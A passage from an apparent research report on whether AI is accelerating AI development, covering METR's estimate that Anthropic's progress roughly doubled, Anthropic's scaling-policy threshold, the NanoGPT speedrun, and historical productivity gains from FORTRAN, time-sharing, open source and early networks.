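| 1.5x (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5x (pre-training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
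| 3x (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated gain of 9 per cent would already be enough at 10x, but at 1.5x the feedback would have to be almost five times as strong. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold further. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out this growth because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

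Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that part can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. But better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, and the 15 per cent calculation doesn't include this feedback.

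In a research note for METR introducing the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The full paper suggests that companies could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute to learn how well one replaces the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

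## Measuring the pace of progress directly

The estimates so far start with single tasks and add assumptions at every step to reach the pace of progress. A forecaster can also measure how fast models improve, look for a change in that rate, and then estimate how much of the change AI caused. The first two steps require no guesses about time shares or elasticities, but the third still requires assumptions because, as METR points out, estimating AI's contribution to a trend also requires estimating what everything else contributed.

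### From benchmark scores to a slope

Single benchmarks are useful only for a short time. A new one is often too hard for every model, and a year or two later the best models get nearly full marks. A capability index joins many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that:

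expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α (alpha) is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. An old model and a new one can be compared without having been scored on the same benchmark, as long as models in between connect them through shared benchmarks.

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and each further unit of capability raises the score to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent. The index can therefore show steady progress where the raw scores seem to level off. But going from 98 to 99 per cent takes about 18 times as large a gain in capability as going from 50 to 51, so a few errors in the answer key can distort the results for the best models.

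"Twice as fast" means different things on different scales. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, used to triple every year. Even steady tripling seems to accelerate when measured in hours, because going from one hour to three adds two hours and going from three to nine adds six. Forecasters avoid this problem by counting doublings. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an update to the measure, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is 2.1 times as many doublings per year as tripling.

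Forecasters can test whether progress has sped up by comparing how well different curves fit the data. Epoch AI tried a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models, and several curves that steepen gradually. Progress had accelerated on three of its four measures of capability, and reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, before coding agents could do much research, so a steeper slope doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration.

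Noise can also hide a change of slope or create a false one. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. An index that combines many benchmarks should be less noisy, but there are still only a few models per company to fit a line to.

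### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, applied this method to data from inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary, reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied company records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR was not paid, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

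The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared its slope since October 2025 with its slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent slope as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

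In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress as it would have at its earlier rate. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

An outsider could not have made the same estimate, because METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place such a model on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. METR worked from records and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI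 builds better AI.)

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have understated the ability of its earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other companies' scores would reflect real ability poorly and the Anthropic-only figure would deserve more weight.

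Whichever figure is right, it describes tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or an expert can check. METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. In the CRUX experiments, agents competently ran hundreds of experiments but wrote papers that reviewers rejected. No common index would have measured the judgement they lacked. If that judgement is improving at its old rate, AI as a whole is improving less than twice as fast as before. The benchmarks behind AECI are also increasingly saturated, so the newest models, which matter most for the recent slope, are the hardest to place on the scale.

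### Ruling out compute and estimating AI's part

Growth in training compute could explain the change in slope only if it had sped up, because the earlier slope already reflects years of fast, steady growth. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that its growth had not sped up.

A rough calculation shows how large the change in compute growth would have had to be. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If a point on that index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch AI's, where ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, then the yearly growth factor for compute would have had to multiply by about eight to add the extra 14 points a year. A company that had been tripling its compute every year would have had to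 start increasing it about 25-fold a year, which would be hard to miss in Anthropic's accounts.

With compute ruled out, the possible causes of the acceleration are better algorithms, better training data, more staff and help from AI itself. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The 80 per cent applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

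METR also thinks other causes probably had some influence on the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

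Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR could publish its main conclusions and the AECI estimates, but Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that this information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since competitors would benefit from knowing what limits a leading company's research. The redactions matter less for the slope, which anyone can examine on the chart, than for the 80 per cent, which rests mainly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

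Readers therefore have to trust METR more than usual. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes METR as a donation-funded non-profit that Anthropic invited in while preparing to sell shares to the public. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. None of this points to a particular error, but a review by a second team with the same access would be a useful check.

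### A single jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that came before, and a larger model can cause a jump in capability without changing the underlying pace of progress. After the first Mythos results, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the increase might be a fluke, that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI, or that it might have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A jump like this lets a company reach some future capabilities early, but the company can't repeat it every few months.

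A jump of this kind can easily be mistaken for a faster trend. Suppose progress continued at 15 points a year, but the company gained an extra nine points at once halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of about 28.5 points a year, almost twice the true rate.

The models that came after the jump help separate the two explanations. If the underlying pace hadn't changed, they should lie along a higher line with the old slope. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue for this from the public models alone, but not if one includes the internal models, which kept improving faster than the old trend. dprkay agrees that METR's data rule out a jump alone. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. This seems more natural than a sudden permanent bend in October 2025, because a company can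 only benefit from a stronger model after its staff start using it. With so few models, though, it is hard to tell a bend from a jump with a smaller bend.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause, in a comment on METR's findings in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The slope of the best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models accounted for that change, while Anthropic's showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. This later change is visible even in the ordinary ECI. Nobody attributed the first doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. The second may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic reached a year later.

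This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 would already be part of the earlier slope, leaving less room for a further increase.

METR partly agrees with this, since it also thinks other causes influenced the change in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. The slope has stayed roughly constant, so if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI's help now sustains most of it, the first effect must have faded about as fast as the second grew. That coincidence is possible, but METR's reasons for believing it happened are redacted. On the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's.

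OpenAI's models are a useful comparison because OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning. Since November 2026, OpenAI has published a similar index, the OpenAI ECI, alongside its usage figures. If AI is now speeding up research at all the leading companies, OpenAI's trend line should steepen a second time. nostalgebraist saw it steepen only once in the public scores. A second increase would be hard to explain by the late arrival of reinforcement learning. A straight line through 2026 would suggest either that agents help Anthropic much more than OpenAI or that they don't yet raise the pace of progress very much.

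### What the slope implies about researchers

A measured pace also allows forecasters to run the calculation from the previous section backwards and estimate researcher uplift. The table does this with Greenblatt's assumptions, in which two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms and labour has an exponent of 0.55. It attributes 80 per cent of each speedup to AI:

| Estimate of the pace | Multiple of the old pace | Pace with AI's part alone | Researcher uplift needed |
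|---|---|---|---|
| METR, all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| dprkay, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| METR, Anthropic alone | 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| High figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 3.0 | 2.60 | 9.3 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5, based on Anthropic's code in the second quarter, falls between the first two rows. So the two approaches agree fairly well if the true pace is about 1.4 to 1.6 times the old pace. If it is 1.9 times, either Kwa's estimate was too low, uplift rose a lot over the summer, or AI's share of the speedup is below 80 per cent.

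Cotra takes the doubling at face value and gets a much higher uplift. Researchers can speed up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, so algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and how much AI contributed to it. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the uplift is the square of that factor, or 4 to 9.

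The last step in the argument allows for diminishing returns. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold. With a return to research of 1, research effort must also grow ninefold a year in the long run instead of threefold, and AI must supply the extra factor of three each year. Cotra therefore estimates that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is perhaps 10, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report informally, although people have overestimated their own speedups before.

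Cotra then concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic has just made about two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, in one year. If its pace doubles again, the next two years' worth will take six months, and if it keeps doubling, the same amount will take three months, then six weeks, and so on. These periods add up to twelve months. Something would stop the doubling before then, but even the first few doublings would produce far more capable models.

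The argument depends on whether each gain in capability speeds up research enough to make the next gain come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15 per cent more research effort for each index point. Even if Cotra's entire tenfold uplift had appeared during the last 29 points, it would be only about 8 per cent per point. Giving experimental compute equal weight reduces this to about 4 per cent, which is below their lowest threshold of 7 per cent. Last year's average gain would then be too small for AI to keep accelerating research without more chips or staff. The latest models may add more per point than the average, and chips and staff are growing, but we can't infer from one past doubling whether the next will come sooner.

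The finding still surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and the people at METR hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026 as having two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that AI's automation of research plausibly caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

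In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also asked for leading indicators, measures that would change before the danger arrived.

Brinsa reports that the public version of the August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, however, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". These figures fit METR's conclusion, in its review of the report, that Anthropic's July models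 might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

The answer depends partly on how the threshold is worded. In April, Anthropic described it as an "AI-attributable doubling". If that means AI's part alone has to double the pace, and AI causes 80 per cent of the speedup, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the old one. On Cotra's reading of the July version, an overall factor of 2 is enough if AI plausibly caused it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes both numbers, so its measurement can't show whether the threshold has been met under either reading.

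The baseline is also disputable. Anthropic's staff already used AI coding tools during much of March 2024 to October 2025. If those tools helped, the earlier slope is too high to represent research without AI, and METR's ratio understates the acceleration. The ratio overstates the acceleration if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in those months, which METR thinks is possible. A company that uses a threshold to trigger precautions would do better to act when the estimate comes close to two than to wait until it clearly exceeds two.

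### Who made each improvement

Progress is easier to attribute when every improvement has a named contributor, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to help classify all 77 speedrun records set by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together, these records made training 31 times as fast.

METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Techniques that contributors took directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted substantially from existing work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas they invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so imported techniques account for more than half of the total gain when measured in doublings. Much of the progress in this contest therefore came from reading the literature and getting known methods to work, both of which AI now does for researchers.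 Inventions became more common later, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the rest.

METR also judged how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting a setting or moving to a new library, together made training about 21 times as fast. An AI agent that had no deep ideas could therefore have produced most of the gain.

By April, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent, each alongside a person. Teams had built all four agents specially for research or optimisation. METR rated their contributions shallow to moderate, and none was an invention. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

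However, METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the agents' records looked much like a random sample of recent human ones. The list also leaves out how much the human partner contributed, how much computing power the agents used and how many attempts failed.

Human researchers spend much of their time on failed attempts too. METR later interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that didn't work. By then the record stood at 82 steps and a 33-fold speedup, equivalent to about 350 gains of 1 per cent. At 16 hours each, they would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. METR can use a figure like this to convert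 the progress an agent makes from an old record into hours of human work.

On a related track, where contestants may change the optimiser and a few settings, AI agents took the lead from humans and then lost it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. The better of the two reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human result of 2,990. By August the human record was 2,600 steps, and the best model in Prime Intellect's later test reached 2,726. People may have used AI to set the new record, so the list of records no longer separates human progress from AI progress, even though it names a contributor for every improvement.

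## Earlier productivity gains in software

Other tools made programming several times faster before coding agents did. Compilers, time-sharing, open-source libraries and online question sites each removed work that had taken up much of a programmer's day. Forecasters can use these examples to set a base rate, the usual result in similar past cases, for how large such gains are and how long they take to spread.

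### FORTRAN and other high-level languages

In the early 1950s, nearly all programmers wrote in machine language, the coded instructions that a computer's circuits carry out, or in assembly language, which gives those instructions short names. Even a simple formula took many steps. Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that a computing centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took a quarter to half of the computer's time.

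John Backus led the IBM team that released FORTRAN in April 1957. Programmers write FORTRAN in a notation close to algebra, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. In 1954 the team predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later showed that line to programmers, according to the *Transcript of Presentation*. The project's working goal was to cut coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

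Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, reported that the first FORTRAN programs had 4 to 20 times fewer statements than the machine instructions they replaced. Coding time seemed to fall by about as much, though the team found this hard to estimate. In their one detailed example, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a job in four hours. He used 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions, and thought that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. If he meant eight-hour days, he worked six times as fast, although the program was about 21 times shorter.

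Better evidence came a year later from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Backus (1958) reports in *Automatic Programming* that the company's cost per debugged instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN. The comparison is fair because the compiler's output was about as long as a hand-written program for the same job. But programming and debugging had made up only half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so cutting their cost to a quarter reduced the total by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, as Amdahl's law would predict.

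Within about 18 months of its release, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for IBM's 704 computers, at some 60 sites. Earlier systems of this kind had slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, which convinced programmers that only people could write efficient code. Backus's team therefore spent most of its effort on making compiled programs run about as fast as hand-written ones. Users then complained about cryptic error messages and slow compilation.

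FORTRAN also made new projects possible. Researchers writing a program to prove geometry theorems expected it to need about 16,000 machine instructions, and felt they could hardly have attempted to write those by hand. The Service Bureau's cost figures don't include that kind of gain.

Brooks (1986) says in *No Silver Bullet* that most observers credit high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. This is a summary of expert opinion, but it is close to the Service Bureau's fourfold saving. Programmers outside scientific computing took much longer to switch to high-level languages. The developers of Unix, for example, didn't rewrite it in one until 1973. Once programmers no longer had to manage registers and memory addresses, they spent more of their time deciding what the program should do.

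### Time-sharing

Programmers in the 1960s usually handed in a deck of punched cards and waited hours for the results, a system called batch processing. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals, so a programmer could fix a mistake and try again straight away. *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975), a report for the US Army, states that suppliers promised productivity increases of 200 to 400 per cent.

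*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) describes one of the first controlled trials of a programming tool. Twelve experienced programmers each debugged one program at a terminal and another with a two-hour wait for every run. They were 50 to 300 per cent faster at the terminal. However, the researchers counted the wait as working time, so a programmer who could do something else in those two hours would have gained less from the terminal. METR's developers had the same difficulty with waiting time when they tried to report how long they had worked while an agent was running. Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"*, a response to an earlier paper on the experiment, objected that the figures for computer time depended heavily on the quirks of one system.

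The trial is now better known for the differences it found between programmers. Debugging times for one of the problems ranged from 6 to 170 hours, a ratio of 28 to 1. This range includes both people working at terminals and people waiting for their results, so it exaggerates the differences in skill. Even so, in a trial with a dozen people, the effect of a few slow programmers can easily be mistaken for the effect of a tool.

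Other trials found much smaller gains. Reaser and Carrow list ten studies in which the median advantage of time-sharing was only 1.2 to 1 in working hours, while batch processing used less computer time by 1.8 to 1. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) describes one of the larger trials, which the Air Force Academy ran with 415 cadets on an introductory course. Batch processing took slightly fewer hours.

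The Army distrusted results from small exercises, so it measured 51 ordinary programming tasks in 1974. Programmers needed 0.94 hours per line of code with batch processing and 0.46 with time-sharing, an improvement by a factor of about 2. The cost per line fell from $11.95 to $7.52, a factor of only 1.6, because the interactive system needed extra equipment and software. A company that pays for a lot of computing to run its agents should expect a similar gap between hours saved and money saved.

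Terminals soon became the bottleneck. The Army had one for every seven programmers, and at busy times a command could take several minutes. Many programmers therefore edited their code at the terminal, then ran it in the background while they did other work. Time-sharing became commercially available around 1965, and the number of interactive systems grew from about 40 in 1967 to thousands by 1975. But the Army didn't start its pilot until 1973, partly because managers had no reliable way to check the suppliers' claims.

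### Open source and question sites

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free, saves companies from having to write the same code themselves. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. According to The Decoder, companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the researchers concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

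The multiplier depends on the unrealistic assumption that each company would write its own copy. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that other firms would sell replacements. The study's appendix gives a value of only $177 million for this case, which would add almost nothing to spending. But that figure seems too low, since it wouldn't cover the cost of writing the packages even once.

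The range is also wide under the study's preferred method. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, which would make total spending 1.8 to 4.9 times as high. Even a correct figure would measure money saved on existing software, and many companies would have done without some of that software. It would not measure how much more a programmer produces.

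Open source took decades to spread. In 1983 Richard Stallman announced the GNU project to write a free operating system, and in 1991 Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux. As companies came to rely on other people's code, they had to choose packages, keep them up to date and fix security holes. The shortage moved from code to maintainers, since a small number of developers look after packages that much of the economy depends on.

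Online question sites replaced manuals, mailing lists and interruptions to colleagues. The best known, Stack Overflow, opened in 2008 and was in wide use within a few years. In 2011 Lena Mamykina and colleagues found that the median time to a first answer, among questions that got one, was 11 minutes. Nobody seems to have measured the site's effect on a programmer's total output, though users often say they couldn't work without it. If searching for answers took a fifth of the working day and the site halved that time, output would rise by only 11 per cent.

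Fast answers also brought a new problem, because programmers had to judge whether to trust them. In a 2016 laboratory study, Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers different sources of help. Those who could use only Stack Overflow produced working code more often than those who used the official documentation, but their code was less secure. Measuring only how quickly the developers got their code working would not have revealed the difference in security.

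### Brooks's nine-tenths argument

Fred Brooks managed the development of one of IBM's largest operating systems in the 1960s. His later paper *No Silver Bullet* divides the difficulty of software into essence and accident. The essential work is specifying, designing and testing the concepts behind a program: its data, its rules and how they fit together. The accidental work is expressing those concepts in a form a computer can run. "Accidental" here means incidental, and includes anything that better tools could in principle remove.

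The limit is Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast tool. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, eliminating it raises productivity by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *a*)

If accidental work takes up nine-tenths of the total, eliminating it produces exactly a tenfold gain. Any real tool only reduces accidental work rather than eliminating it, so it can't produce a tenfold gain unless that work takes up more than nine-tenths of the total.

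The formula also helps explain why later tools disappointed people who remembered FORTRAN. Each tool that removes accidental work leaves less for the next one to remove. Suppose a job took 100 hours in machine language, 90 of them accidental. A fivefold productivity gain cuts it to 20 hours, of which 10 are still essential. A perfect tool could then remove the other 10, but that would only double productivity.

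The arithmetic is correct, but Brooks's belief that accidental work no longer made up nine-tenths of the total was a judgement, and he offered no time study to support it. His conclusion was also narrower than people often remember. He wrote that no single development promised a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, but he thought many innovations together could achieve one.

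### How his predictions held up

Brooks expected the programming language Ada to make a substantial but not revolutionary difference, mainly by prompting employers to train people in better design. Ada survives mostly in fields such as defence and aviation, so he was right that it would not be revolutionary but probably overestimated its effect. He had higher hopes for object-oriented programming, which groups data with the operations that act on it. It became standard practice but did not bring a tenfold gain. He was also right that diagrams would not replace written code for most professional work.

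Brooks's most successful prediction was that buying software would matter more than writing it faster. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford $250,000 for a payroll program that matched the firm's own procedures. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 machine changed those procedures to fit a standard package. Brooks called this mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering, and open source later extended it. He also recommended rapid prototypes and growing a program in small steps, both now common practice.

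Brooks returned to the argument in a follow-up chapter in 1995. *Ch 17* (1999), a set of lecture notes on that chapter, cites two estimates of how much productivity had risen, both below tenfold. Capers Jones, a software measurement specialist, estimated a factor of three, and Edward Yourdon, a consultant, estimated a factor of five.

Brooks was least successful in judging automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a description of the problem. This worked for narrow jobs such as sorting, where people already knew the possible methods and how to choose among them. He found it hard to imagine how it could work for ordinary software. His forecast held for the decade it covered, but general-purpose agents now write ordinary software from a description.

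### Whether AI agents escape the argument

The nine-tenths limit applies only to tools that don't reduce the essential work. A compiler can't suggest that a program should store its data differently, but an agent can propose a design, criticise it, build it and test it. If an agent does some of the essential work, the speedup isn't limited to 1/(1 − *a*).

Agents can also speed up essential work by building prototypes, which Brooks recommended. He thought that clients could not fully specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it, so he saw prototyping as a way to reduce the essential difficulty. If an agent can build five versions in an afternoon, the client can discover what is wrong with the specification much sooner. Brooks also thought that expert systems, the leading AI programs of his time, could help most by giving inexperienced programmers the knowledge of the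 best ones, a task for which today's agents are far better suited.

The case against starts with his remark that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it". An agent can draft a specification, but someone must still decide whether it describes the right thing. Much of what a program must do comes from arbitrary rules, other systems and people's habits, which an agent can't work out by reasoning alone. Epoch AI's tests found that models struggled to infer an unwritten standard from examples. In research, the equivalent of a specification is the choice of question and experiment, and the agents in the CRUX study did badly at both.

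Better testing doesn't fully solve this problem. Brooks pointed out that even a perfect proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification. An agent can quickly produce a program that runs correctly but measures the wrong thing, as in Epoch AI's pilot experiment.

How far agents can exceed Brooks's limit depends on how much they speed up the essential work. If accidental work is half of the total, and agents eliminate it and double the speed of the essential work, productivity rises fourfold. A tenfold gain would require the essential work to go five times as fast. The strict form of Brooks's limit probably no longer applies to agents, since they already do some design, but there is little evidence that they make specification and judgement several times faster.

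### Why decades of progress are hard to measure

Lines of code are the simplest measure of output, but the FORTRAN example shows how badly they can mislead. The programmer expected to write about 42 instructions an hour by hand, and he wrote about 12 statements an hour with FORTRAN. Counting lines would have shown his output falling by 72 per cent when he was working six times as fast.

In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points to avoid this problem. An analyst counts what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts, the reports it produces and the files it keeps, and weights each item by its complexity. The total doesn't depend on the programming language. But choosing the weights requires judgement, and the method suits business software much better than research code, where a change that halves the time needed to train a model may add no function points.

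Both measures become less reliable when projects grow more ambitious. Brooks observed that people keep finding new uses for successful software and then ask for changes to support them. If programmers use a better tool to attempt harder projects, their output may look flat while its value grows. The measured gain then depends on whether it is calculated for the old projects or the new ones, as in METR's example of documents and pull requests.

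Counting lines of code tends to understate the gain from FORTRAN, because a compiler let people express the same program in fewer lines. Agents can produce extra lines with almost no effort, so a count like Anthropic's is more likely to overstate the gain than to understate it. A better measure would follow the Service Bureau and divide the full cost, including debugging and computing, by the amount of working software. The Bureau could do this because both methods produced programs of similar length. A company today would first need corrections like those Kwa and Rush discuss.

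### The range of gains and delays

A tool's effect on the whole field depends on how many people use it and how much it helps them. If FORTRAN produced half of the instructions at a quarter of the old cost, the average cost per instruction fell to 62.5 per cent of what it had been, a 1.6-fold productivity gain in about 18 months. The table compares this gain with those from the other tools, assuming that high-level languages took roughly 20 years to spread and time-sharing roughly ten.

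| Tool | Gain for its users | Average yearly growth while it spread |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN on the IBM 704 | about 4x per instruction | 37% |
| High-level languages | at least 5x, by general opinion | 8% or more |
| Time-sharing | 1.2x to 2x in hours | 2% to 7% |
| Open source | no reliable figure | unknown |
| Question sites | no reliable figure | unknown |

Kwa's estimate that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive is within the historical range, but a tenfold gain would be well outside it. The speed is unusual, since most of the gain would have come in less than two years. The closest precedent is FORTRAN, which spread quickly because one supplier sent it to a small number of expert users who all had the same type of computer. The few AI companies that build their own agents can adopt them at least as fast, while the rest of the software industry may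 need a decade.

These cases are probably a poor guide to the average new tool, because people remember the successes. Expert systems and diagram-based programming also attracted large claims, and neither transformed the work of most programmers. A forecaster who knew only that experts were excited about a tool should expect smaller gains than the table suggests. Coding agents are already past the stage where expert excitement is the only evidence, so gains of two to five times on programming are a reasonable starting point, with a smaller effect on a researcher's work as a whole.

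## Earlier productivity gains in science

Better programming tools led fairly directly to more working software. In science, more steps lie between an easier task and a discovery, and those steps can reduce or erase the gain. Communication, literature search, drug screening and protein prediction have each become much easier since the 1980s, so economists can compare how each step changed with how the research around it changed.

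### Cheaper communication and search

BITNET was an early computer network that carried email and data files between universities. It connected three institutions by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990. Because universities joined in different years, *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) could compare pairs that were both connected with pairs that weren't yet both connected. It followed 270 American universities from 1981 to 1991 using papers in seven electrical engineering journals.

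Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, they were about 40 per cent more likely to publish together in a given year. The increase didn't start before they connected, and most of it came two or three years afterwards. For pairs of one top-ranked and one middle-ranked university, the increase was 133 per cent, and it was greatest when the two were near each other. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that BITNET let researchers divide the work. For example, a group with expensive equipment could run an experiment and send the data elsewhere for analysis.

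These are large changes from a low base, since only about one pair in 750 published together in an average year. The study also can't show whether total productivity rose, because the seven journals published a fairly steady number of papers. Patents are better evidence that BITNET led to additional work. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams.

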